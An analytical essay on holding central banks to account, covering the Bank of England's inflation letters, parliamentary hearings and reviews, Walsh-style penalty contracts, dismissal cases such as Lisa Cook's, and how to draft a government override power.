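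One argument for keeping the explanation private is that the Governor can be more candid. Traders will read every word of a published letter, which is one reason for him to say the target will be met in "the medium term" rather than name a year. In a private report he could admit a mistake or tell the minister bluntly that government borrowing was part of the problem.

If the report is private, only the government will know what its writer admitted. Ministers could quote the helpful parts and leave out the rest, and outsiders couldn't compare the forecast with the result. If the purpose is to let outsiders hold the body to its explanation, a private report doesn't serve it. Where a passage is sensitive, the rule can let the body withhold it for a fixed time, perhaps six months, and publish the rest at once.

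### Whether the letters change anything

We don't know whether letters steady the public's expectations of inflation, move market prices or alter the committee's later decisions. We also haven't confirmed whether anyone has measured these effects, so a drafter should look for studies before promising any of them.

The letter's effects on markets would be difficult to measure, because it comes out with the interest rate decision and the minutes, and traders already know from the published inflation figure that it is coming. On 17 September 2026 the pound fell by about half a cent and government bond yields dropped sharply. But the committee also held its rate that day, warned that rates might have to rise and unexpectedly paused its bond sales for six months, so nobody could say how much of the movement, if any, the letter caused.

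A better test would compare households' expectations after months when inflation was just inside the band with their expectations after months when it was just outside, since the economy should be similar and only the letter differs. For example, inflation was 3.0% in February 2026, which required no letter, and 3.1% in August, which did. A war began between those two months, so that pair is useless on its own, and researchers would need dozens like it. Britain produced only eight letters in the three years to September 2026, most of them about inflation well outside the band.

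It is also hard to tell whether the letter affects later decisions. Bailey wrote in April that the committee stood ready to act, and in November it raised the rate to 4%, but it might well have done so without writing anything. Without better evidence, the case for the letter has to rest on the record it leaves.

### Routine letters, and the case for judging procedure

Critics complain that the letters have become a ritual in which the Bank blames events abroad. The three letters from September 2025 to April 2026 give them some support. In September the committee was holding its rate at 4% and expecting inflation to peak, in December it cut the rate, and in April it was facing an energy shock. Yet the passage that ought to deal with the horizon and the government's objectives is almost word for word the same in all three letters, down to the list of factors the committee considers. The Chancellor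 therefore can't learn much from it about any of the three situations.

The complaint about outside shocks is only partly fair. Bailey blamed the war in April and world food prices in 2025, but in December he also put much of the remaining overshoot down to past wage growth at home. More oddly, he credited the Bank's own policy in all three letters with helping to bring inflation or price pressures down, but never asked whether it had contributed to the overshoot. The committee had been cutting rates since August 2024, and inflation had risen from 1.7% in September 2024 to 3.8% in July 2025. The cuts may have had little to do with it, given how slowly they work, but a reader can't tell from the letters.

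The reply to the critics is that even a dull letter puts a dated statement on the record. In HM Treasury's *Letter from the Chancellor of the Exchequer to the Governor* (2021), dated 23 September, Sunak noted the Bank's forecast that inflation, then 3.2%, would continue to rise "temporarily". Thirteen months later it was 11.1%, and nobody can now claim that the Bank had warned him of a rise that large. The record can also help the Bank, as when inflation peaked below its forecast in 2025. I find this reply convincing, but only for statements that contain a number or a date.

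In *Opening the Black-Box of Central Banks*, Castañeda and Romero ask whether the failure of 2022 came from bad forecasting tools or too much discretion, and who should be responsible for it. Their longer article, "Central bank independence with procedural accountability", proposes judging a central bank by how it reaches its decisions. The details of their proposal are unconfirmed, but their own example shows what such a test might involve. In the three months to June 2020, a broad measure of money grew at an annualised rate of more than 19%. Reviewers could ask whether the committee discussed that figure and why members set it aside. They could answer from the committee's papers within weeks, without waiting to see what happened to inflation, and a good reason for ignoring the figure would count in the committee's favour even if the reason later proved wrong.

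A procedural test needs a procedure to compare the committee's conduct with. According to ABC Money, the Bank has written that when inflation is close to target and shocks are small, the remit can be read as allowing it almost complete discretion. The Bank is apparently considering publishing a statement of its strategy, although this is unconfirmed. If the statement set out in advance how the committee would normally respond to events such as a rise in energy prices, the Governor could say in each letter whether the committee had followed the strategy and, if not, explain why. A statement that only repeated the list of factors from the existing letters would add nothing.

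### A checklist for the author

A letter that others can hold against its author should do the following:

1. Print the forecasts from the previous letter beside the results, including the ones that went wrong.
2. Divide the whole miss among its causes, in percentage points, with a separate line for the part that the body can't explain.
3. Discuss whether the body's own earlier decisions made the miss larger.
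4. Give a year or quarter for the return to target, how close counts as a return, and the assumptions behind the date.
5. Compare the chosen path with at least one faster path, with an estimate of the output or jobs that the faster one would have cost.
6. Name the evidence that would make the body change course, such as a stated rate of wage growth.
7. Report the vote and the reasons of any members who disagreed.
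8. Name a date on which somebody outside the body will compare the letter with what happened and publish the result.

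## Parliamentary hearings, outside reviews and dismissal

A published explanation is only useful if somebody later compares it with what happened. In Britain that job falls mainly to the Treasury Committee, a cross-party select committee of MPs in the House of Commons that examines the Treasury and the public bodies around it. It regularly questions members of the Monetary Policy Committee and, according to the House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee's *Making an independent Bank of England work better* (2023), holds a hearing for each new member.

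### The session of 3 September 2025

The Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records 46 numbered questions to four of the nine people who set British interest rates: Bailey, Deputy Governor Clare Lombardelli, and two outside members, Megan Greene and Alan Taylor. Lombardelli and Taylor had each sent a written report in August, so MPs could prepare questions about their individual views.

The MPs started with the August vote, which had split the committee three ways. Four members wanted to cut the rate from 4.25% by a quarter of a point, four wanted to hold it, and Taylor wanted to cut it by half a point. Bailey held a second ballot rather than calling this a tie and using his casting vote, and Taylor moved to the smaller cut. Bailey told the MPs he was thinking of the precedent. A Governor who preferred to hold would have faced an awkward choice between backing his own view and following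 the five members who wanted a cut.

The chair, Meg Hillier, then asked each witness to explain their vote. Greene had voted to hold because she feared that high inflation would last. Bank research suggested that households and firms become more sensitive to inflation once it reaches 3% to 4%, and the Bank expected it to peak at 4%. Lombardelli had also voted to hold, partly because the economy's weakness might come from a lack of supply, which would do less to bring inflation down. Taylor saw more danger of a slump. Firms were telling him they planned pay rises of around 3% the following year, and he expected goods shut out of America by tariffs to arrive cheaply in Europe. Bailey was more worried about jobs than Greene and Lombardelli were.

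A letter that the Governor writes for the whole committee can't easily show disagreements like these. Greene and Taylor also gave reasons that later events could support or undermine, and MPs can ask them about those events at a future session.

The follow-up questions were weaker. Lola McEvoy asked whether the Bank was too pessimistic, because growth had beaten its forecasts two quarters in a row. Lombardelli said that the errors were balanced, and Bailey added that the Bank had been over in six of the last ten quarters and under in four. Ten quarters are too few to rule out bias. If quarters were independent, a forecaster who tended to be over 70% of the time would still have about a 35% chance of being over in six or fewer of them. No MP asked for a longer record or for the same count on inflation.

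Harriett Baldwin asked Bailey for the committee's worst judgement calls over five years in which prices had risen by 28%, when a 2% target implied a little over 10%. Bailey instead cited shocks: the pandemic, the war in Ukraine and a post-pandemic fall in the supply of workers, which he admitted he still didn't really understand. Baldwin objected that gas prices had returned to their pre-war level, but she then moved on to the Budget, and Bailey never had to name a decision he regretted.

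The chair closed the session during an argument over the cost of quantitative tightening, the Bank's policy of running down the government bonds it had bought to support the economy. Yuan Yang complained that the Bank had described an increase in the estimated cost as "modest" when the lifetime figure was £16 billion. She then cited an estimate that selling bonds, instead of waiting for them to mature, could cost more than £60 billion. Bailey rejected that number, arguing that in an efficient market the two methods should cost the same over time. An analyst with a few weeks and access to the Bank's models could have tested that assumption, but the MPs had neither the time nor the access.

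Some questions get a fuller answer in writing. Bailey promised a note on how the Bank would cope with a crisis over Taiwan, and data on the cost of personal loans. The published record of an earlier session includes a similar follow-up letter, *Correspondence from Andrew Bailey, Governor of the Bank of England* (Bailey, 2025), which the committee put online eleven days after its date. But the committee can't change the interest rate or the target, or dismiss anybody. If a witness avoids a question, its main remedies are to ask again and to criticise him in public.

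### What researchers have found in the transcripts

Fraccaroli, Giovannini and Jamet (2020), in a European Central Bank (ECB) working paper, used text analysis to compare the topics and tone of parliamentary hearings of the ECB, the Bank of England and the Federal Reserve between 1999 and 2019. They appear to have found that the topics depended mainly on each bank's legal objectives. Legislators talked less about price stability when unemployment was high, and the tone was more negative when inflation was further from target or the economy was more uncertain. This summary is unconfirmed and needs to be checked against the paper before it is cited.

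If the findings hold, legislators react to a miss even when no rule requires it. It is harder to measure whether their reactions are useful, because software of this kind could correctly classify Baldwin's question and Bailey's reply as being about inflation without detecting that he hadn't answered her.

Cheryl Schonhardt-Bailey, a political scientist, has studied whether the two sides respond to each other's reasons, which she calls deliberation. Her 2022 book on British committees covers hearings on monetary policy, financial stability, and taxes and spending in the Parliament of 2010 to 2015. She analyzed the text of the hearings, studied gestures and expressions on video, and interviewed participants. She seems to have found that the two sides responded to each other better on monetary policy than on taxes and spending, where party loyalty got in the way. Her 2013 book examined the Federal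 Reserve's own meetings and its appearances before Congress from 1976 to 2008, and is apparently less flattering about the legislators. These descriptions are also unconfirmed.

Her British result, if it is right, suggests that hearings work best on subjects where the parties have no fixed positions. This advantage is fragile because parties tend to start taking positions when a target is missed for a long time. As far as is known, neither study shows that a hearing changed a later interest rate decision.

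### What a review can add

The House of Lords Economic Affairs Committee opened an inquiry in March 2023 and reported almost nine months later, in November. It heard from former officials and critics as well as the Bank, and examined the whole period since 1997. The committee answered the question Baldwin would ask two years later, blaming the persistence of high inflation partly on the Bank's own errors, including too much reliance on poor forecasting models and too little challenge to the view that inflation would soon pass.

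The peers also examined the government's part in the system, which the Bank could hardly do itself. They found that ministers had kept adding to the matters the Bank must consider, with little public discussion. The Treasury also ran the selection of outside members of the Monetary Policy Committee, and three of the four Deputy Governors had worked at the Treasury. The peers asked for an independent review of appointments and for the Chancellor to publish remit letters in draft. They also wanted Parliament to review the Bank's remit, operations and performance every five years, but not individual policy decisions.

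The report appears to have changed little. Bailey (2024), in *Economic Affairs Committee report*, declined a proposed memorandum with the government's debt managers because the arrangements were already public. He also defended having four Deputy Governors at the Bank, which the peers had suggested might be too many, and left the proposals on appointments to the government. The minister told the Lords that the government had simplified the remit of the Financial Policy Committee (Parallel Parliament, *Bank of England (Economic Affairs Committee Report) Debate*, 2024). That simplification doesn't seem to have lasted, since by October 2026 a new Chancellor was asking the committee to consider AI as well. It is unconfirmed whether any Chancellor has published a draft remit letter.

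Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, led a narrower review, of the Bank of England's forecasting, that had more effect. The Bank's governing board, the Court, announced the review in July 2023, and Bernanke made twelve recommendations the following April, according to the Bank's *Forecasting for Monetary Policy making and communication* (2024). Central Banking's *Bernanke calls for total redesign of BoE forecasting* reports that he found "significant shortcomings" in the Bank's main model, Compass. He also advised the Bank to replace its fan chart, which shows a range of likely paths around one central forecast, with published alternative scenarios. The Bank accepted all twelve recommendations the day he made them, according to MNI's *Bernanke review tells BOE to shift to scenario analysis*.

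Seventeen months later Baldwin asked what had happened to the recommendations. Lombardelli told the Treasury Committee that staff had re-estimated Compass and given it a much more detailed energy sector, but that a full set of new models would take a few more years. The Bank still used the fan chart because it hadn't decided how best to show uncertainty. The three energy scenarios it published in April 2026 were closer to what Bernanke had wanted. The hearing was useful because Baldwin had a list of accepted recommendations to check, which made it harder for Lombardelli to answer in general terms.

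The Bank probably acted on Bernanke's advice more readily because it had asked for it. But the body that commissions a review also chooses its question. The Bank asked Bernanke about forecasting, so his review could not settle whether the committee should have raised rates earlier or whether the Treasury had too much say over its members.

The Bank also has a permanent reviewer, its Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the chair of the Court and not to the Governor. The economist Jagjit Chadha told the peers that this was still a little too much like the Bank marking its own homework. The journalist Martin Wolf worried that an official outside body that constantly assessed the Bank's forecasts would confuse people about whose view counted. A review every few years would avoid most of that confusion, since it wouldn't offer a rival forecast each quarter.

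On 24 September 2026 the Treasury Committee opened an inquiry that comes close to the periodic review the peers proposed. Its questions include whether the Bank has exceeded its remit, whether the government or Parliament has undermined the Bank's independence, and whether the Bernanke changes are working. Evidence was due by 6 November. No resulting change to the rules has been found, although the Bank has had to set out in writing what it would keep and what it might improve.

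One weakness of the review is that the MPs are also asking whether the Bank is properly accountable, which means judging their own hearings. Another is that the committee chose when to start, and did so after five years in which inflation was mostly above target. A committee that chooses its own timing may never examine a decade in which inflation stayed near target by luck. Drafters can address both problems by writing the date of the next review into the law and assigning it to people who don't conduct the regular hearings.

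### A penalty for each point of inflation

Hearings and reviews embarrass people but impose no direct penalty. In 1995 the economist Carl Walsh worked out how large such a penalty should be if a government could write a contract with its central banker.

Suppose that output rises above normal by *a* for each point of inflation that people didn't expect. The central banker would like output to be *k* above normal, and puts a weight *b* on keeping inflation at target. If π is inflation above target and πᵉ is what people expected it to be, the central banker wants to make this total as small as possible:

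½(*a*(π − πᵉ) − *k*)² + ½*b*π²

People set their wages and prices first, so the central banker takes πᵉ as given. Raising inflation slightly brings output closer to the goal, with a marginal benefit of *a*(*k* − *a*(π − πᵉ)) and a marginal harm of *b*π. The central banker raises inflation until the two are equal. But people can work this out in advance, so on average they expect the inflation they get. Without the surprise, the equation becomes *ak* = *b*π, and inflation is *ak*/*b* above target.

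With *a* = 1, *k* = 2 and *b* = 1, the process goes like this:

| Inflation above target that people expect | What the central banker then chooses | Output above normal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 1 point | 1 point |
| 1 point | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 points | 2 points | none |

Only the outcome in the last row can continue, because it is the only one that matches what people expected. In that outcome, the country has 2 points of extra inflation and no extra output.

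Walsh's remedy is to penalize the central banker by *ak* for each point of inflation. In this example *ak* is 2, so the first point of surprise inflation brings the central banker a benefit of 2 and a penalty of 2. The central banker therefore has no reason to create it, and expected and actual inflation are both at target.

The penalty also lets the central banker respond to shocks. If a bad harvest cuts output by 2 points, the central banker under this contract lets inflation rise by 1 point, and output ends up 1 point below normal. A central banker with no wish to push output above normal would do the same. Choosing somebody who cares more about inflation, as the economist Kenneth Rogoff had suggested in 1985, works less well here. If *b* is 3 instead of 1, the excess inflation falls to two-thirds of a point, but the same harvest leaves output 1.5 points below normal.

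The practical difficulty is determining *k*. Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Federal Reserve, objected that the central bankers he knew didn't try to push output above normal. If he was right, *k* is zero and so is the correct penalty. A government that imposed a penalty of 2 anyway would get inflation 2 points below target, which under a symmetric target is as much a miss as inflation 2 points above it.

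Another economist, Bennett McCallum, objected that the government has to enforce the contract, even though it is usually the one that wants the extra output. Once people have settled their wages expecting the penalty to be enforced, ministers gain by waiving it. An independent enforcer could help, but the whole scheme would then depend on that enforcer.

### New Zealand's power to dismiss for poor results

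New Zealand came nearest to making a missed target legal grounds for dismissal. Its Reserve Bank Act of 1989 reportedly let the government remove the Governor if his performance in meeting the agreed inflation target was "inadequate". That wording and the history that follows are unconfirmed.

Dismissal is a cruder penalty than Walsh's, because a governor can lose the job only once. As an illustration, if every breach of a 1-point band ends in dismissal and inflation has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the chance of dismissal rises from 5% to 50% when average inflation drifts 1 point above target. It reaches 98% at 2 points, and a third point adds only about 2 percentage points, so a governor who is already far off target adds very little to the risk of dismissal by going further.

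The New Zealand law required ministers to decide whether the Governor's performance was inadequate. In 1995 and 1996 underlying inflation seems to have gone slightly above the target range, which was then 0% to 2%. The Reserve Bank's outside directors considered the performance of the Governor, Don Brash, and didn't recommend his removal. After the 1996 election a new government widened the range to 0% to 3%. Brash kept his job until he left for politics in 2002.

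The small breach was a poor test of whether the threat of dismissal was empty. Brash may have worked harder to keep inflation low because he knew he could be dismissed, but it's equally possible that he would have done so anyway. One governor's career isn't enough evidence to tell which.

The experience suggests that ministers will hesitate to dismiss a governor over a few tenths of a point. Drafters should therefore expect ministers to use this power only after a large miss, when an outside shock is most likely to be involved. That is one more reason to make removal depend on a published review of the governor's decisions rather than on the inflation figure.

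### "For cause" and the case of Lisa Cook

The US Federal Reserve Act gives members of the Fed's Board of Governors 14-year terms and lets the president remove them only "for cause", which it doesn't define. Jefferson Public Radio's *Supreme Court says Fed's Lisa Cook can stay in her job* (2026) takes the phrase to mean neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. On that reading, the president can't dismiss a governor for voting in good faith for an interest rate that turns out to be wrong.

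No president had tried to remove a Federal Reserve governor until August 2025, when Donald Trump announced that he was firing Lisa Cook. He accused her of naming two properties as her main home on mortgage applications. She denied it and sued. Both applications predate her nomination to the Board, according to Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026), and her lawyers say she described one of the properties as a vacation home.

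On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court voted five to four to block Cook's dismissal for the time being. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the president couldn't remove Fed governors at will, and that she was entitled to notice of the charges and a chance to answer them. Trump had argued that a post on his social media site was notice enough. Roberts added that Cook had no right to an audience with the president or to a full trial.

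The justices didn't decide whether the accusation was true. The Korea Herald's *US Supreme Court rejects Trump bid to fire Fed's Cook but expands* reports that on the same day the court gave presidents more power to fire the heads of other agencies and overturned a 1935 precedent. The Fed's protection therefore rests partly on its special history, and Americans who design a new expert body can't assume that a court would give it the same protection.

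The Straits Times' *Trump renews bid to fire Fed's Cook with fresh White House inquiry* reports that Trump responded to the ruling by appointing a committee in October to investigate Cook and tell him whether there was cause to remove her. Its three members are his assistant for economic policy, the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the acting director of the Office of Government Ethics. He ordered a closed four-hour hearing at the White House, first set for 5 November and later moved to 14 December.

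Cook's lawyers at first welcomed the chance to present her case. By 17 November they had told the White House that she wouldn't appear, saying the process was unfair and its outcome predetermined, according to ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026). CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes, lawyer* suggests that the refusal was conditional, and quotes a lawyer as saying she had "no legal obligation" to attend. Her lawsuit has returned to a district court, where the judge gave both sides until 6 November to propose how it should proceed. In mid-November 2026 Cook was still in her post, and no independent body had ruled on the facts.

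The president's supporters reasonably argue that somebody who lied to a lender shouldn't set rules for lenders, which a central bank also supervises. But a committee that the accuser picked from his own administration is a poor way to find out whether Cook lied. The committee may formally give her notice and a hearing, and a court may still have to decide whether that is enough.

### Dismissal as an undeclared override

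Trump has said for more than a year that interest rates should be lower, and the Fed raised them in September 2026. Cook has always voted with the majority. She calls the mortgage charge a pretext, while Trump calls it a matter of honesty, and outsiders can't know his motive. This is a problem for anyone drafting a dismissal rule, because the same procedure would work for removing an official over dishonesty or over interest rate policy.

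A government that replaces a committee member can change policy without mentioning interest rates, whereas using a formal override, such as the British Treasury's emergency power, forces it to admit that it wants a different policy. The target stays in place, so the public will keep blaming the committee for results that ministers have indirectly chosen. The change can also outlast any emergency. Cook's term, for example, runs until 2038, and a replacement could serve the rest of it.

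Replacing one member of a rate-setting committee can be enough to change its decision. In August 2025 the Bank of England cut its rate by five votes to four, and it would have held the rate if one member of that majority had been replaced by someone who preferred to hold. The Fed's rate-setting committee has twelve votes, so a president would normally need several vacancies to change a decision. But even without a vacancy, members who have watched a colleague go through a year of investigations may start to vote more cautiously.

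American law has some safeguards. The Senate has to confirm a replacement, and Cook has kept her vote while the courts consider her case. However, senators examine the nominee rather than the reasons for removing the predecessor, and they may not be much of an obstacle to a president whose party controls the Senate.

Drafters can make dismissal less useful as a substitute for an override. The law should list the grounds for removal, such as serious misconduct or incapacity, and state that a vote, a forecast or a missed target is never sufficient grounds by itself. A judge or another person whom the minister didn't choose should establish the facts and publish the reasons for the findings. Until then, the member should keep voting unless the judge or other fact-finder agrees to a suspension. For conduct before the appointment, the law could require proof that the member hid it from those who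 appointed them.

The law could also require Parliament's consent to a dismissal. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility is the likely model, since the Chancellor is understood to need the Treasury Committee's agreement to dismiss its chair, although this is unconfirmed. Finally, ministers would gain much less from dismissing a member just before an important vote if the law kept the seat empty for six months or required them to fill it from a list that Parliament had approved before the dispute began.

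## Drafting a government power of override

Unlike a dismissal, a formal override makes ministers change policy openly, and lawmakers can attach conditions to it. Britain's version, section 19 of the *Bank of England Act 1998*, has seven short subsections.

### Section 19, clause by clause

The Treasury must consult the Governor before it gives the Bank a direction, but it doesn't need his agreement. It doesn't have to consult the other eight members of the Monetary Policy Committee or publish what the Governor told it. English courts generally expect public bodies to consult while they can still change their minds, so a telephone call an hour before the announcement might not count as consultation. A drafter who wants the Governor's advice on the record would have to require him to give it in writing.

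The Treasury must also be "satisfied" that the directions are "required" both in the public interest and by "extreme economic circumstances". Ministers will nearly always believe their own orders are in the public interest, so the second test is the main obstacle, although the section doesn't define it. The word "required" narrows the power further. A deep recession may well be extreme, but it doesn't require a direction if the committee is already cutting rates as fast as the Treasury would like.

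An order can contain directions "with respect to monetary policy", which is wide enough to cover an interest rate or a programme of bond purchases, and probably a new goal. The order can also make "consequential modifications" to the Act's rules on the committee. Those rules include the duty to publish minutes, which ministers might want to suspend if most members opposed the order. Lawyers could argue about whether suspending it was a consequential change, so a drafter should state explicitly that an order cannot alter this duty.

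The order takes effect before Parliament votes on it. The Treasury lays it before Parliament after making it, and the order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses approve it. The 28 days exclude any time when Parliament is dissolved or prorogued (formally closed between sessions), or when either House is on a break of more than four days. Even with approval, an order lasts at most three months, and parliamentary breaks don't extend that limit.

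Together, the two time limits could let ministers direct monetary policy for the full three months without winning a vote. Suppose the Treasury makes an order on the day Parliament leaves for a six-week summer break. Parliament returns for two weeks in September and then breaks for another four, which is roughly the pattern of recent years. Twelve weeks after the order, only 14 of the 28 days have counted, and the three months run out about a week later. Section 19 also doesn't stop the Treasury from making a new order on the day the old one ends. A drafter could close the first gap by requiring ministers to recall Parliament within a week, and the second by requiring a vote in advance for any further order in the following year.

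Under the last subsection, section 11 of the Act has no effect while an order is in force. Section 11 contains the Bank's monetary policy objectives, so the Bank would have no legal duty to keep prices stable during that time, even if the order were narrow. If the Treasury directed the Bank only to buy a certain kind of bond, the committee would presumably still set the interest rate, but with no statutory objective to guide it. A better provision would suspend the objectives only where they conflict with the order.

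### Why a missed target should not open the power

A missed target is neither necessary nor sufficient for an order under section 19. Inflation of 3.1% would miss the target without being extreme, and a war or a collapse of the payment system could meet both tests even with inflation on target.

If ministers had been able to use the override whenever the Bank had to write a letter, they could have taken over interest rates eight times in the three years to September 2026. Inflation was too high each time, so the Bank was keeping rates higher than many borrowers and ministers would have liked. Governments delegate interest rate decisions largely to keep ministers from making them at such times.

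An override power would also make the Governor's letters less frank. He already has little reason to admit a mistake in them, and he would have even less if an admission gave the Treasury an argument for an order.

A very large miss can reasonably count as evidence of an emergency, but the law shouldn't treat it as proof. Critics could reasonably argue that a government should be able to step in when a body misses its target badly for years, and inflation of 11.1% in October 2022 was arguably an extreme circumstance. But the Treasury would still have had to be satisfied that the situation required its directions, which means having some reason to think its own policy would work better than the committee's. If the committee is simply bad at its job, ministers can order a review, appoint different people when terms end or ask Parliament for a new law.

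### How other countries write the power

Section 11 of the Parliament of Australia's *Reserve Bank Act 1959* (1959), in the version in force since March 2025, applies when the government and one of the Reserve Bank's boards disagree about whether a policy is "directed to the greatest advantage of the people of Australia". The Treasurer (Australia's finance minister) and the board must then try to agree. If they fail, the board gives the Treasurer a written statement. The Governor-General, acting on ministers' advice, may then decide the Bank's policy by order. Within 15 sitting days, the Treasurer must give Parliament the order, a statement by the government and the board's statement. Australians could therefore read the experts' objections, which section 19 doesn't guarantee in Britain.

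The Australian government's original bill would have removed the override power for monetary policy (Senate Economics Legislation Committee, 2024). The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) kept the power. It repealed only the first subsection, about keeping the government informed, and put a similar duty in a new section.

Since that reform, the new Monetary Policy Board must aim for price stability and full employment, but the override still depends on the "greatest advantage" wording from the old board's general duty. The Treasurer could therefore have legal grounds for overruling the new board even when it is doing what the Act requires. The Act also gives each board member "complete discretion" and freedom from government direction, but only "subject to this Act", so an order under section 11 prevails.

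Section 14 of Canada's *Bank of Canada Act* (1985) requires the finance minister and the Governor to consult regularly. If they still disagree about monetary policy, the minister can consult the Governor again and, with the cabinet's approval, issue a written directive that the Bank must follow. The directive has to be "in specific terms and applicable for a specified period", which should rule out a vague instruction to favour borrowers. But the Act sets no maximum period, so a minister could specify ten years.

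New Zealand lets ministers change the Reserve Bank's goal. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1964* required the Bank to carry out, within its powers, whatever monetary policy the government sent it in writing. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 1989* made price stability the Bank's job, but section 12 allowed the government to direct it to pursue a different economic objective instead. Under wording introduced by the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018*, such an order can last up to 12 months.

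New Zealand kept the power in section 125 of the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021*. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Economic Objective) Amendment Act 2023*, which removed the employment objective, also amended section 125 so that an order can either add to the price stability objective or replace it. It is unconfirmed whether the 12-month limit carried over unchanged.

The euro area has no override. Article 130 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids the European Central Bank and its decision-makers from seeking or taking instructions from EU institutions, national governments or anybody else. The governments also promise not to try to influence them. No parliament can repeal this protection alone, because every member state has to agree to change the treaty.

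| | Britain | Australia | Canada | New Zealand | Euro area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Treasury | Governor-General, on ministers' advice | Finance minister, with cabinet approval | Governor-General, on the minister's advice | Nobody |
| Test | Public interest and extreme economic circumstances | Disagreement about the "greatest advantage" of Australians | Difference of opinion on monetary policy | None found | – |
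| Consultation | With the Governor | Treasurer and board must try to agree | Regular, and again before a directive | Unconfirmed | – |
| What ministers may change | Monetary policy, and some rules on the committee | The Bank's policy | Monetary policy, in specific terms | The economic objective | Nothing |
| Publication | Order goes to Parliament | Order and both sides' statements go to Parliament within 15 sitting days | Official gazette at once, then Parliament within 15 days if it is sitting | Unconfirmed | – |
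| Duration | Up to 3 months | No limit | Any stated period | Up to 12 months (2018 text) | – |
| Legislative approval | Both Houses within 28 days | None | None | Unconfirmed | – |

Another option, as in Europe, is to have no override. But Salib and Skinner (2020), in *Executive Override of Central Banks*, suggest that a narrow written power may protect a central bank better than none. They compare Britain, where the Treasury has several such powers and has never used them, with the United States, where the law gives the president no comparable power and presidents have informally pressured the Federal Reserve instead. A minister who can lawfully intervene has less excuse for private threats, and Parliament can see when he uses the power.

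This is plausible, but a comparison of two countries can't prove it, because much else differs between them. The argument is also weaker for the European Central Bank, since no single government can pressure it as a president can pressure the Fed. A drafter in a single country is closer to the American situation, and probably does better with a narrow override power than with none.

### Changing the target or dictating the instrument

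A New Zealand order changes the Bank's objective, but the Monetary Policy Committee still chooses the interest rate. A Canadian directive can set the rate itself.

Suppose a government facing a slump wants cheaper credit for six months. It could order the central bank to set its rate at 2%, or to put employment ahead of inflation. Three weeks later the currency falls sharply. If the order fixed the rate, finance ministry officials would have to notice the problem, work out a better rate and issue another order, with fewer economists than the central bank has. If the order changed the objective, the central bank's rate-setting committee could respond at its next meeting.

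If the government fixes the interest rate itself, everyone can see whether the bank obeyed and whose decision it was. A new objective such as "support growth" is easier for a reluctant committee to follow half-heartedly, and easier for a minister to disown later. Some emergencies also call for one specific act, such as buying government bonds the next morning. A sensible compromise would make a change of objective the normal form of override, require the new objective to include a number or a clear ranking of goals, and limit orders about instruments to a few weeks.

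Whatever form the override takes, ministers may be able to get the same result more easily by changing the target. In Britain the Chancellor could raise the inflation target from 2% to 4% in a remit letter, without an emergency or a vote, and the Bank of England would then have reason to set lower rates. The New Zealand Government's *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Replacement of Remit for Monetary Policy Committee) Order* (2021) replaced the committee's remit that March and also set out a policy of supporting more sustainable house prices. That was an ordinary revision, and ministers are entitled to revise a target they are responsible for. But strict conditions on an override achieve little if ministers can avoid them by writing a letter. The law could allow changes to the target only on a fixed date each year and delay their effect by six months, so that a government in a hurry would have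 to use the override and meet its conditions.

New Zealand's 2021 Act has two further limits worth borrowing. Ministers can direct the Bank's dealings in foreign currency, which could work against its monetary policy, but the Act excuses the Bank from complying in certain cases. Ministers also can't use most other directions under the Act to tell the Bank what to do about a particular person. The second limit would matter even more for a body that licenses or fines companies, because ministers could otherwise use an override to help a friend or punish a critic.

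### Approval before or after the order takes effect

Britain, Australia and Canada all let an override take effect without a prior vote, which is easy to defend in a currency crisis. If Parliament spent three days debating whether to hold down the interest rate, investors would sell the currency during the debate, and the government might cause the crisis it was trying to prevent.

Approval afterwards is a weaker check than permission beforehand, because MPs would be voting on a policy that banks and borrowers had already adjusted to. Reversing it after four weeks could be disruptive, so some MPs who would have refused permission at the start might let it stand. In the Commons, the government's own majority would usually approve the order anyway. The Lords would be more of an obstacle, since both Houses must agree and British governments usually lack a majority there.

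The Australian and Canadian Acts require ministers to inform Parliament of the order, but not to get its approval. Ministers might still lose a vote of confidence over the order.

A drafter can set different approval rules for different cases. An order could take effect at once but lapse after seven days unless the legislature approved it, with the legislature recalled automatically if it was in recess. An extension could require a vote before it took effect, because ministers would by then have had time to make their case. For a body whose decisions don't move markets within hours, the legislature should normally have to approve an override before it takes effect.

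### Vague tests, precise tests and the courts

The British test is the strictest of those in the table, but it is still vague. The Canadian test rules out almost nothing, since ministers who want to overrule a central bank disagree with it by definition. The Australian wording adds little, because a Treasurer who disagrees with the board will naturally think another policy would be better for the country.

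A drafter could replace such phrases with numbers, for example by allowing an override only after output has fallen by 5% in a year. Ministers and judges could then see whether the condition was met. But output figures arrive weeks or months late, and the number would be useless in an emergency the drafter hadn't imagined. Ministers would also be tempted to treat the number as permission to override, even when the expert body was handling the slump well.

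Salib and Skinner count four powers by which the Treasury can direct the Bank of England, and find that Parliament defined some more successfully than others. The newest, created after the 2007–08 crisis, deals with threats to financial stability. It has specified triggers, limits on what the Treasury can order and a detailed procedure. Lawmakers could be precise because they had just lived through the kind of event they were writing about, an advantage nobody has when drafting a general reserve power.

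The law could leave a phrase like "extreme economic circumstances" undefined but list grounds that are not enough for an override, such as a missed target, a forecast of one, or a disagreement about the interest rate. Ministers would also have to publish their evidence with the order. They could still act in an unforeseen crisis, but they would break the law if they used the power for the most likely bad reasons.

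The wording also affects what a court can do. Salib and Skinner expect British courts to have the final say on what the terms mean and whether the Treasury used its power lawfully. A court could strike down the order if the Treasury never consulted the Governor. But if the Treasury had consulted him and had some evidence of an emergency, few judges would want to decide whether the circumstances were extreme enough. If the law listed excluded reasons, judges would only have to decide whether ministers had relied on one.

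Since ordinary borrowers would struggle to bring a case, a drafter could give the right to sue to the expert body itself, or to any member who voted against complying. A three-month order could easily expire before a court ruled on it, so the law should require a ruling within two or three weeks. The order should stand until the court rules, because banks and traders need to know which interest rate applies.

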